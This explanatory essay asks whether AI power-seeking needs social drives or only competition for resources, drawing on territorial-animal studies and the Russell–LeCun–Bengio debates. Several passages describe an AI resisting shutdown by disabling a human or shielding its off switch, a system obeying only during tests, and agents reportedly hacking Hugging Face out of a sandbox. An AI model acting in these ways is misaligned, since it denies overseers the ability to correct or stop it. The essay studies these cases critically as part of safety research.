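# Does control-seeking require sociality, or is competition for resources enough?

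## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Control-seeking means acting to gain or keep influence over resources, other agents or one's own continued operation. Animals do it when they defend feeding grounds, and people do it when they compete for office. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who mostly call it power-seeking, disagree about whether machines would do it too. Part of that disagreement is about where the behaviour comes from in animals. Some researchers trace it to social life, because members of group-living species compete for rank and many have evolved to want it. Others think that scarce resources, or just having a goal, would produce similar behaviour in a creature with no social life.

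The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a prominent advocate of the social explanation. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate. In later remarks reported by ThePrint, he attributed the human desire to dominate to our being "social animals who crave prestige". He has also cited orangutans as clever animals that lack this desire because they are not social. The dispute is still current, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported LeCun's position in October 2026.

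If control-seeking comes only from social drives, engineers can prevent it in an AI by leaving those drives out. If it has other sources, an AI with no interest in rank could still hoard computing power or resist being switched off. A non-social design might also prevent some forms of control-seeking but not others, so both "control-seeking" and "non-social" need dividing into specific kinds before evidence can help answer the question.

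### Four kinds of control-seeking

| Kind | Meaning | What it requires besides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | Acquiring or storing something useful, whether or not anyone else wants it | Something useful to gather or keep |
| Exclusion | Keeping others away from a resource | A resource and at least one rival |
| Domination | Making others yield or obey across repeated encounters | Another agent, met more than once |
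| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid death, shutdown or replacement | Something that could end or replace the agent |

North American red squirrels combine resource control with exclusion. *Seasonal, spatial, and maternal effects on gut microbiome in wild red squirrels* reports that adults of both sexes defend exclusive territories around a midden, a central hoard of spruce cones that they need to survive the winter. Juveniles that fail to get a territory before their first winter generally die. Storing and defending usually go together in this species, but they are separate acts. A squirrel alone in a forest would still need cones in winter and could still store them, but it would have no other squirrels to keep out.

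The same separation appears in a computer experiment. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained simulated agents to collect apples that regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. A patch stripped bare does not recover until the game restarts. An agent on its own learned to harvest without exhausting the supply, so it controlled a resource with no one else present. The researchers then put twelve agents in one world and gave one of them a beam that took any other agent it hit out of the game for 25 time steps. Hitting others earned no reward in itself, but the agent with the beam learned to hold a territory and collected more apples than the rest.

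Domination requires repeated encounters between the same individuals, whereas exclusion can happen between strangers who meet once. The classic case of domination is the pecking order of hens, which Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) bases the modern concept on Drews's definition of dominance as a pattern of repeated contests between two individuals in which the same one keeps winning and the other yields by default instead of escalating. By this definition, a single fight over a carcass does not establish dominance, however lopsided it is, and neither does being well fed. Primatologists in the mid-twentieth century often used access to food and mates as a proxy for dominance, but aggression, mating and access to food turned out to be only weakly correlated in many cases.

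Machines can also form pecking orders. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied reward-trained agents, which learn only from reward in their environment, with no human text or demonstrations. Groups of six repeatedly played Chicken in random pairs. In this game a player does best by standing firm against an opponent who backs down, and both do very badly if neither backs down. The agents earned nothing for rank itself, but they settled into stable hierarchies in which some consistently gave way to others. The pattern weakened as the researchers scrambled the agents' information about whom they were facing. In this game, at least, domination depended on agents meeting their opponents often and being able to tell them apart.

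Self-preservation can occur with no other agent around, since cold or a flat battery can end an agent just as an enemy can. *Eavesdropping grey squirrels infer safety from bird chatter* describes how grey squirrels frequently stop while feeding to scan their surroundings, presumably for predators. Watching for hawks is not social behaviour in any useful sense, even though a hawk is another agent. A robot that returns to its charger before its battery dies is a similar case among machines, and it is also a good example for introducing the vocabulary of goals and reward.

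### Goals and reward in one small example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes a recycling robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, here the robot's control program. The textbook counts the motors and sensors as part of the environment. The state is the situation on which the agent bases its choice, and this robot has only two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge.

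After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue and recharge it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward over time, and the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count in that total:

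G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, it gives distant rewards almost full weight.

The textbook leaves most of the quantities as symbols, so suppose that a search yields two cans on average and a wait yields half a can. Suppose also that a search begun on high charge leaves the battery low half the time, and that a search begun on low charge flattens it half the time. With γ = 0.9 the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The value of each state under that policy, meaning the expected total reward from there on, follows from two equations:

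V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½V(high) + ½V(low)]

V(low) = 0.9 × V(high)

These give values of about 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. If the robot on low charge instead searched once more before returning to this policy, the value would be about 11.3, and if it waited once, about 11.7. A robot with γ = 0 would wait rather than recharge, because waiting earns half a can on the next step and recharging earns nothing. With these numbers, the switch to recharging comes at γ = 2/7, and a robot that gives the future less weight than that never recharges.

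The robot charges its battery so that it can collect cans, and it gets no reward for the charge itself. Philosophers would call collecting cans its final goal and staying charged an instrumental one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes, and instrumental goals as what it pursues as means to those ends.

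Even without the −3 penalty for a flat battery, the robot does better to recharge if running flat ends its operation permanently. Recharging is still worth 12.4, while one more search on low charge is now worth only about 6.6, because half the time the robot loses every can it would have collected later. If the robot is instead rescued without penalty, one more search is worth about 12.8, and it does better to risk running flat, since rescue also recharges it. How much reason the robot has to protect its own operation depends on how many cans it would lose by shutting down.

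The distinction between ends and means also applies to rank. The textbook advises rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when that loses the game. A status drive, a built-in motive to rank above others for its own sake, is like a reward for captures. An agent without one can still seek rank if rank helps it get something else, just as a chess program rewarded only for winning will still capture pieces.

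### What biologists mean by "solitary"

Solitary species are the first place to test the social explanation in nature. A solitary species is one whose adults mostly forage and sleep alone. In *Some solitary mammals have surprisingly social lives*, Makuya specifies that both sexes do so more than half the time and meet mainly for courtship and mating. *Correlated evolution of social organization and lifespan in mammals* applies criteria from the biologists Kappeler and van Schaik, under which solitary animals rarely coordinate their foraging, resting or movement with others except to mate and raise young. Occasional gatherings do not disqualify a species, so sika deer and sea otters count as solitary. Red squirrels are a clearer case. *Red Squirrel Middens Influence Abundance but Not Diversity of Other Vertebrates* describes them as "highly territorial and solitary".

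Makuya, Pillay and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant mothers*, explain that the label "solitary" describes a species' social organisation, or who lives with whom. This is only one part of its social system, alongside mating, care of the young and social structure, which is how individuals interact. An animal that lives alone can still interact a lot with others, since it has to find mates and its range often overlaps with those of its neighbours. According to *Sources of variation in social tolerance in mouse lemurs (Microcebus spp.)*, many solitary primates are rarely strictly territorial and so meet others of their species regularly. Some contact is indirect, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Community structure of the solitary giant pandas*, argue that such contact holds panda society together.

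The meetings are not necessarily hostile either. In *The secret social life of solitary mammals*, Makuya and Schradin (2024) reject biologists' earlier assumption that solitary mammals meet only to mate or to dispute territory, citing research on seven solitary species of the weasel family. Makuya and colleagues watched bush Karoo rats, small South African rodents that mostly live alone, in 2,062 observation sessions over about two years. They recorded social interactions in 230 of the sessions, and only 34% of the interactions were aggressive. Familiarity may reduce aggression. Many territorial animals are less aggressive towards neighbours they know than towards strangers, which is called the "dear enemy" effect. *Social environment shapes female settlement decisions in a solitary carnivore* suggests that something similar may explain why female brown bears settle near familiar females.

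This limits what we can conclude from solitary animals. Sociality here means living in groups or in lasting relationships, so a rat whose grown daughter lives next door is arguably social. A squirrel that defends its midden shows that exclusion does not require group living, but not what an agent would do if it had no mother, familiar neighbours or social ancestors.

### Five meanings of "non-social"

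An AI could lack all of those, but "non-social" is just as loose a word for machines as "solitary" is for mammals. It can mean at least five things:

- The AI has no status drive. Nothing in its reward or its motives favours ranking above others for its own sake.
- It has no lasting relationships. It may meet other agents, but it does not deal with the same ones again and again.
- It has no model of other minds. It responds to others as it would to weather or traffic, without representing what they want or believe.
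- There are no other agents in its world.
- Its training included no human social data, such as stories, arguments or records of how people treat one another.

An AI can be non-social in one of these senses but not in another. Perolat and colleagues' apple collectors had no status reward and no human data, and each learned independently with an algorithm designed for a single agent, but they shared a world. Rachum and colleagues' agents also had no status reward or human data, but they met the same opponents repeatedly. A language-model agent (a model trained on human text and used to choose actions in an environment) may work alone and still have learned from a large amount of text about human rivalry.

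By definition, an AI with no other agents in its world cannot exclude or dominate anyone, though it can still stockpile resources and protect itself. An AI that never deals with the same agent twice can exclude others but cannot dominate them. The definitions don't rule out any of the four kinds of control-seeking for an AI that lacks a status drive or was trained without human social data. We need evidence to tell whether those changes make control-seeking less likely, and the answer may differ from one sense of "non-social" to the next. A world with no other agents rules out the most kinds of control-seeking, but it is also the hardest condition to arrange, because an AI that does useful work for people has at least those people in its world.

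### Four positions

The social-evolution view, held by LeCun, is that control-seeking comes from drives that evolution built into social animals, and that a machine without those drives would not seek control. The resource-competition view is that agents will struggle for control whenever they need the same limited things. A reply to LeCun on the online forum LessWrong, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, makes the related point that dominant behaviour in animals is often a means to food or mates. A third view is that having almost any goal is enough, even without rivals. It draws on the thesis of instrumental convergence, set out by Bostrom (2012) in *The superintelligent will*, that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The fourth view is that control-seeking depends on an agent's goals and situation. The philosophers Gallow and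 Thorstad, whose criticisms Tarsney takes up, lend it support by questioning whether the general case for power-seeking has been made.

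## The view that control-seeking comes from social evolution

The social-evolution view depends on distinguishing what a creature can do from what it wants. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* in response to a common science fiction plot in which a computer becomes intelligent, acts to protect itself and ends up ruling people. They thought this plot confused intelligence with the drive to dominate.

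### Intelligence without ambition

They define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal. This definition leaves the goal open. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns and claws do, but like them it does not itself create a drive to dominate. They suggest that people link intelligence with domination because our primate ancestors were often violent and used their intelligence to win social dominance, which helped them reproduce.

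Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured whatever improved survival and reproduction and so left survival instincts in the nervous systems of "even the simplest organisms". AI systems did not go through this process and had no need to develop such an instinct. Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

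Many of the view's critics accept its starting point. Bostrom, who set out the thesis of instrumental convergence, argues in the same paper that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The weak step is the one from "AI did not evolve" to "AI will not protect itself", because evolution may not be the only source of self-preservation. The can-collecting robot, for instance, recharges only because doing so earns it more reward. Zador and LeCun could fairly reply that the robot has no instinct, but whether a machine resists being switched off because of instinct or calculation makes little difference to the person trying to switch it off.

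To show that dominance does not follow from intelligence, the article compares males and females in two clever animals.

| Animal | Social life | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Female Asian elephants | Tightly cooperative groups | No clear dominance hierarchy |
| Male elephants | Looser groups | Frequent fights for dominance |
| Female orangutans | Largely solitary | Do not seek dominance |
| Male orangutans | Largely solitary | Occasional fights over females |

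Sociality explains these four cases poorly. The female elephants have the closest social lives and no clear hierarchy, while the male orangutans live mostly alone and fight. Sex explains the cases much better, and Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence. But testosterone is part of how a male's body produces the behaviour, and doesn't explain why natural selection favoured it. For both species, the article attributes that to males competing for mates. One male's success leaves fewer chances for the others, so the examples fit the resource-competition view at least as well as the social one. An AI has no testosterone, but it may still need resources that others also need.

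The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that intelligence and motivation are separate, and that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, an inherently competitive process, produced both the reasoning and the goals. He thinks it is a mistake to treat these goals as part of intelligence itself. In an earlier essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he suggested that people who predict an AI takeover are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. He wrote that they rarely consider whether AI might develop along female lines and solve problems with no wish to dominate anyone.

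Pinker's argument requires competition during evolution, but not group living. A solitary animal that fights its neighbours for territory fits his argument, because it also descends from successful competitors, but it is a serious problem for LeCun's later argument.

### The orangutan argument

LeCun later put more weight on social life. In a post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he predicted that AI will eventually surpass people in every domain but that people will still set the agenda. He argued that evolution gave humans a hierarchical social structure and, with it, a drive to dominate that is stronger in some people than in others. He called this drive entirely separate from intelligence. He said that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves also have it, while orangutans are clever but lack it because they are not social.

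This claim is stronger than the one in the 2019 article because it names group living as the cause. But it depends heavily on a single species, and LeCun's own article with Zador reports that males of that species fight over females. A defender could fairly answer that an occasional fight does not amount to domination, but this narrows the claim, because a male that drives a rival away from a female is still excluding him. An AI that excluded people from something they needed would be dangerous even if it had no interest in rank.

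LeCun compares the AI he wants to a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". He returned to the idea in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), when James Manyika, a Google executive, asked whether AI would make discoveries by itself. LeCun expected AI to work for a long time like a staff of research assistants, perhaps better at research than the scientists directing them, and said "we will still be their boss". He also compared the relationship to a PhD student's with an adviser, except that the student is supposed to become autonomous eventually.

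The comparison shows that people can have great ability without ambition, since many brilliant people have no wish to run anything, but it doesn't show that a lack of ambition removes every reason to seek control. A deputy who would hate the top job may still fight hard for her project's budget and resist a reorganisation that would end the project.

The Decoder also reports LeCun's claim that AI is not designed to compete with humans for the same resources. Much of the argument depends on this separate premise. People have cleared large areas of orangutan forest for timber and farmland, without any urge to outrank orangutans. If AI systems came to need land, energy or computing power that people also needed, the lack of a drive to dominate would not be enough to protect us.

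### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, other researchers challenged it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. The main critic was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written widely on controlling AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, mediated.

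Russell described a simple mathematical model in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee and a human might switch it off. If the agent can disable the human first, the best plan includes doing so, even though the agent has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or leave out a way to add new ones. He added that any machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power.

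In these replies, LeCun does not deny that the robot would have a reason to protect itself while fetching the coffee, and in the first he assumes that it would. He had moved from the article's position, that AI has no survival instinct, to arguing that designers can keep machine self-preservation within safe limits. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and would need different evidence from a claim about evolution.

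Zador also asked why disabling the human should be the best plan in Russell's model. He argued that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful robot could find a gentler solution, such as an impenetrable shield around its off switch. Russell replied that he had only stated what was optimal in his model, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. A robot that shielded its off switch would not be attacking people, but it would still be preserving itself, which is a form of control-seeking.

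Russell and Zador disagreed about how likely the robot would be to be stopped if it disabled the human. Suppose the robot has a probability *p* of being switched off before it gets the coffee if it leaves the human alone, and a probability *r* of being stopped by someone else if it disables the human. If these are the only risks and the robot loses the same amount either way, disabling the human is the better plan only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Russell's model in effect sets *r* to zero, so any chance of shutdown is enough. Zador thought *r* would usually be large in the real world. The calculation does not include an evolved drive to dominate.

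LeCun's most direct answer to Russell was about orangutans. He argued that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination in non-social animals. The reasoning is that control would be useful to an orangutan too, so if usefulness were enough to produce domination, orangutans would dominate. The argument has the merit of testing a claim about goals against real animals, but the fights between males count against it. Domination may also bring little benefit to an animal that rarely meets others. If so, orangutans don't show how a strongly motivated agent would behave when control was very useful.

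Each side conceded some points. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and correct them when bad effects appear. Zador agreed that aligning machines with human values is important and unsolved. Bengio accepted LeCun's point that people can shape a machine's objectives much more directly than a person's. Russell conceded the least. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, Russell acknowledged that the company had managed to change the objective, which LeCun thought was the important part, but he took the example as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

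Bengio summarized the remaining disagreement as partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem of misaligned values, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. This describes the policy dispute well but leaves out a confusion that runs through the whole thread. LeCun and Zador denied that AI would have a motive to dominate, while Russell claimed that domination could be useful to an AI with some other motive, and both can be right. It would have been more useful to ask how often control-seeking is the best plan, or the one that training produces, across the goals and environments that AI systems are likely to have, but nobody in the thread framed the question that way.

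LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. That claim is now out of date. By July 2026, as Forlini reports, OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". His explanation involves no drive to dominate, but Russell's coffee robot had no such drive either and was also doing what someone had asked.

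### Whether AI should have goals at all

By 2026 Bengio had become LeCun's opponent. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February, he argued that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, like an idealised scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed in a written reply, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), because he thought no system could do anything useful without an objective. He proposed building systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety limits they must obey.

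In the reply, LeCun also conceded Bengio's point that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He said this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". In 2019 he and Zador had argued that AI would be free of our drives because it had not been through our evolution. But a model trained to imitate human writing can pick up patterns of rivalry and self-protection that the writers evolved, even though it did not evolve them itself. So even if the social-evolution view is correct about where the wish to dominate comes from, today's language models may not be free of it.

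Bengio similarly told a Montreal audience that current systems develop hidden goals such as self-preservation both from human data and from later training on human feedback, according to an attendee's notes in *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). Someone asked whether an AI without agency would be less capable, since animals became capable because they needed to act. Bengio answered that engineers need not follow evolution's path or build machines with self-preservation instincts. This matches the view Zador and LeCun held in 2019, except that they thought machines would normally lack such instincts, whereas Bengio thinks a new training method will be needed to achieve this.

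LeCun's remedy produces a machine that can do nothing but pursue its goal, like Russell's coffee robot, so its safety depends on how complete its built-in limits are. Bengio's remedy avoids this problem for the predictor itself, but he still expects there to be agents. He told Wiblin in an interview that in the short term a predictor without goals could help monitor the untrusted agents that companies already use, and he has also said that people could build agents on top of such a predictor. Both researchers therefore expect some AI systems to pursue goals, but they disagree about where those goals should come from and what should constrain them.

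LeCun's most recent public remarks are less about AI's motives and more about its ability. On 12 October, he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction, because current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also expected progress to be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. In November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, called an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*).

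These remarks may be right about current systems, but they do not support the social-evolution view. If intelligence had nothing to do with domination, it would not matter whether AI was smart enough to take over. An argument from limited ability also gets weaker as systems improve, and LeCun expects them to surpass people eventually.

### Whether AI escapes selection

Pinker, Zador and LeCun all assume that natural selection acted on animals but not on machines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection requires variation, some way for later generations to resemble earlier ones, and differences in how well the variants spread, but it does not require genes or sex. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions. Developers build many different systems and base new ones on those that succeeded, and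 companies and armies make more use of whichever systems serve them best.

An organisation that hands more decisions to AI may outperform a more cautious rival, which must then follow or fall behind. Over many rounds of this competition, Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to be the ones that are good at spreading, including by deceiving people or gaining influence over them. This doesn't require anyone to want the outcome or the systems to have any social life, so Hendrycks's argument bears on Pinker's point about competition rather than LeCun's about orangutans.

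The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet the minimal definition of natural selection and still be very unlike what happens in the wild. They argue that AI development looks more like domestication. Just as breeders can select docile animals, developers and customers can favour obedient, unaggressive AI systems, even in a fiercely competitive market, because those are the systems people want to buy. But they accept that AI systems could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks describes if the systems went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

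Domestication better describes how companies develop AI today, since people still decide which systems to train and release. This is only partly reassuring, because the result depends on what breeders select for. People have bred dogs to be gentle, but they have also bred cocks to fight, and an army might also want an aggressive machine. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. A developer who rewards obedient behaviour in tests may get an obedient system, or one that recognises tests and obeys only during them.

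Schjelderup-Ebbe found the pecking order in domestic hens. Thousands of years of breeding had made them easy for people to manage, but they still dominated one another. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the hens inherited that behaviour from wild ancestors, which an AI does not have. Still, it suggests that selecting for docility towards people may not produce docility towards other agents.

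### What the view predicts

Versions of this view differ in what they predict about solitary animals. All are consistent with such animals storing food and fleeing from predators, because natural selection gives survival instincts to every kind of organism. LeCun's orangutan argument predicts that solitary animals will not dominate one another and, in its broadest form, that they will have little interest in controlling others at all. A solitary species in which the same animals repeatedly yield to the same neighbours would be strong evidence against this argument. Pinker's version predicts contests wherever ancestors gained by competing, whether or not they lived in groups. The article by Zador and LeCun falls somewhere between the two, because its subtitle traces the impulse to dominate to the survival instinct, which solitary animals have as much as social ones.

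Even solitary animals have some social ties, so artificial agents offer a cleaner test. If domination requires an evolved social drive, then agents that learn only from reward, with no human data and no reward for rank, should not develop it. Rachum and colleagues' Chicken-playing agents formed hierarchies, which counts against that prediction, at least for agents that meet repeatedly. A defender can still appeal to LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are weak. If so, agents that seek control only as a means should give it up once it stops serving their goals, and a modest penalty should be enough to deter them. Agents with a real status drive should keep competing for rank even when doing so somewhat hinders their other goals.

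## The view that competition for resources is enough

Golden-winged sunbirds, which feed on nectar in the highlands of Kenya, chase rivals away from their flowers in some seasons and share the flowers in others, depending largely on how much nectar there is. The resource-competition view generalises from cases like this one. It holds that an agent will try to exclude others from something it needs whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so, even if it has no interest in rank or company.

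### When defence pays

The best-developed version of this idea comes from research on territories, the areas that animals defend against others. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), Jerram Brown proposed a general explanation of why some birds hold territories and others do not. First, there has to be competition for a resource, which he defined as there being less of it than would be best for all the animals that use it. This doesn't require hostility, because two birds that never meet can still compete for the same berries. Second, the resource has to be economically defendable, meaning that an animal gains more by keeping others away than it loses in time, energy, missed opportunities and injuries.

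Brandt's cormorants nest on cliffs along the Pacific coast and catch all their food at sea. They can't defend an area of ocean, so however scarce fish become, they defend only the nest and a few feet around it. Sage grouse could defend food, but in the breeding season they have plenty of it and would gain nothing by defending it. Instead, the males fight over small display grounds where females come to choose a mate.

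Later biologists compared defence with the best peaceful alternative. Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre (2001), in *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food*, describe a resource as economically defendable if the net benefits of defending it exceed those of a non-aggressive strategy. In symbols, an animal should defend a resource when

E − D > S

where E is what it gets from exclusive use, D is the cost of defence and S is what it gets by sharing.

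This rule produces two thresholds. Suppose four animals visit a patch of food. Each can use at most 12 units a day, and keeping the other three away takes 3 units' worth of energy.

| Food in the patch | Exclusive use (E) | Equal share (S) | Net gain from defence (E − D − S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 3 | +6 |
| 36 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 48 | 12 | 12 | −3 |

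Defending the patch is worthwhile only when it holds between 4 and 36 units of food. With less, even the whole patch is too poor to justify the effort, and with more, an equal share already gives each animal nearly all it can use. Oldfield, Harris and Hofmann (2015), in *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway*, describe the same pattern in real animals, which tend to scatter to search for food when it is sparse and to stop guarding it when it is abundant.

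The number of rivals has a similar effect. If the patch holds 12 units and keeping out each rival uses 1 unit, defence brings the largest net gain with two or three rivals and no net gain with eleven or with none.

Goldberg and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Grant and others, add factors related to how a resource is spread over space and time. An owner can guard clumped food more easily because it has less ground to patrol. Food that arrives all at once is harder to guard, since other animals can eat while the owner is chasing one of them away. If food appears reliably in the same place or at the same hour, it is worth being there to claim it. But a very concentrated resource may attract more competitors than an owner can handle, as Mukherjee, De Nardo and Lüpold (2026) note in *Sex-specific site preferences in response to resource value in Drosophila prolongata*.

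Goldberg and colleagues tested two of these factors on Zenaida doves in Barbados. On most of the island these doves defend territories all year, but at a harbour where grain spills in large, short-lived patches, they feed in flocks of up to 120 with little aggression. The researchers put out seed at six harbour sites, either packed into a square 8 centimetres across or scattered over one 6 metres across. They did this at the same time every day in some periods and at haphazard times in others. Clumping and predictable timing each significantly increased aggression only when combined with the other. When the seed was both clumped and predictable, aggression was highest with about five other doves nearby and mostly fell as more gathered.

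*Population density, resource patterning and territoriality* (1981) reports a similar combination of effects in an aquarium experiment with pygmy sunfish. Males held territories at every population density when their prey was reliably in a central clump, but only at intermediate density when the prey was scattered.

### The sunbirds' energy budget

Frank Gill and Larry Wolf estimated what golden-winged sunbirds gain and lose by defending feeding territories in a 1975 paper that became a textbook example. Gill later told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, that Brown's papers were "seminal" for the project. Sunbirds suit this kind of estimate because they store so little energy that a day without food can kill them. An animal with larger reserves could lose more than it gained for weeks before the effects showed.

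The College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes, works through the study. A sunbird uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour sitting, 1.0 foraging and 3.0 chasing intruders. Gill and Wolf derived these figures from research on other birds and did not measure them on sunbirds directly. The bird needs about 13 kilocalories a day, a microlitre of nectar contains 0.7 calories, and each flower takes about 1.5 seconds to visit. If flowers hold V microlitres each, the time the bird must spend foraging is

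hours of foraging = 7.74 / V

At 1 microlitre per flower, the bird has to visit more than 18,000 flowers a day. Doubling the nectar halves the work.

Defended flowers hold more nectar because fewer birds drain them. If defence raises the average from 2 microlitres to 3, the owner's foraging time falls from 3.87 hours to 2.58. Sitting uses 0.6 kilocalories an hour less than foraging, so the owner saves about 0.77 kilocalories if it sits for the extra 1.29 hours. Gill and Wolf found that an owner spent about 17 minutes a day on defence. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so those 17 minutes use about 0.74 kilocalories more than sitting would.

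| Nectar per flower, undefended and defended | Foraging time saved | Energy saved | Cost of defence | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 microlitres | 3.87 hours | 2.32 kcal | 0.74 kcal | +1.58 kcal |
| 2 and 3 microlitres | 1.29 hours | 0.77 kcal | 0.74 kcal | +0.03 kcal |
| 4 and 6 microlitres | 0.65 hours | 0.39 kcal | 0.74 kcal | −0.35 kcal |

Defence is clearly worthwhile when flowers hold little nectar, but it is clearly wasteful when they hold a lot. In between, the gain is so small that a slight error in estimating what the bird expends would turn it into a loss. Once undefended flowers hold more than about 6.3 microlitres, 17 minutes of defence cannot produce a net gain, however full the defended flowers are, because the bird has too little foraging time left to save.

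In *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), Gill and Wolf later compared two non-breeding seasons, when the birds had no mates to fight over. They marked flowers and recorded every visitor over four-hour mornings. In the dry season of 1973, flowers were scarce and some males held territories. These males lost an average of 8% of the available nectar to other birds. In 1975, which was wetter, flowers were more plentiful and the birds mostly did not defend them. Males lost at least 36% that year. Since the two groups come mainly from different years, something other than defence may account for part of the gap.

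The 1975 birds provide a better test of the model. They got 2.7 microlitres from each undefended flower. According to the model, spending 2% to 3% of the day on defence would have been worthwhile only if it raised this yield to between 4.0 and 5.5 microlitres. But even if no other bird had touched the flowers, they would have yielded only 4.4 on average, so most birds had little to gain by fighting, and they did not fight. Some birds did become territorial on occasional days when undefended flowers gave only 1 to 1.5 microlitres. The lowest yields on defended flowers came just before the owners abandoned their territories, which fits the lower threshold.

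The sunbirds gave up control when it stopped being useful, as LeCun's claim about weak instrumental goals predicts. But while control was useful, defence burned energy more than seven times as fast as sitting still. A motive can therefore be strong even if it switches off under some conditions.

The sunbirds' rivals also included other species. About half of the nectar that non-territorial males lost went to malachite sunbirds and variable sunbirds, which territorial males drove off along with their own kind. Wanting nectar from the same flowers was enough to bring these birds into conflict, even when they did not belong to the same species or group.

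Carpenter and MacMillen's *Threshold model of feeding territoriality* (1975) tested a similar model on Hawaiian honeycreepers and also found support for it. The amount of nectar the flowers produced mattered more than the pressure from intruders. Competition does not always lead to defence, though. Gill later studied long-billed hermits, Costa Rican hummingbirds that compete for nectar by making rounds of flowers they do not defend. A more accurate version of the resource-competition view is therefore that competition produces exclusion when the resource is economically defendable.

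### Hummingbirds at 45 feeders

In the sunbird studies, the food was distributed naturally. Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014), in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, controlled the distribution by setting up 45 identical feeders, 100 metres apart, across 44 hectares of fields and forest in Quebec. They glued tiny electronic tags to the birds' backs, and an antenna on each feeder's single perch registered any tagged bird drinking there. They followed 88 males this way over three breeding seasons, from 2007 to 2009.

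The researchers tested whether a male that concentrated on one feeder kept other males away from it. On average, a male made 63% of its daily visits to its favourite feeder, compared with the 38% expected if it had chosen at random among the feeders it used. Using a statistical model, they estimated that rivals made 53% fewer visits to a feeder when a male made all its visits there than when it made almost none. The effect varied a lot between males, and some did not reduce their rivals' visits at all.

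At least some of the effect was probably due to active defence, because 17% of the 2,459 visits that observers watched directly ended in a chase. Some of it might instead have come from rivals avoiding feeders that another male used heavily.

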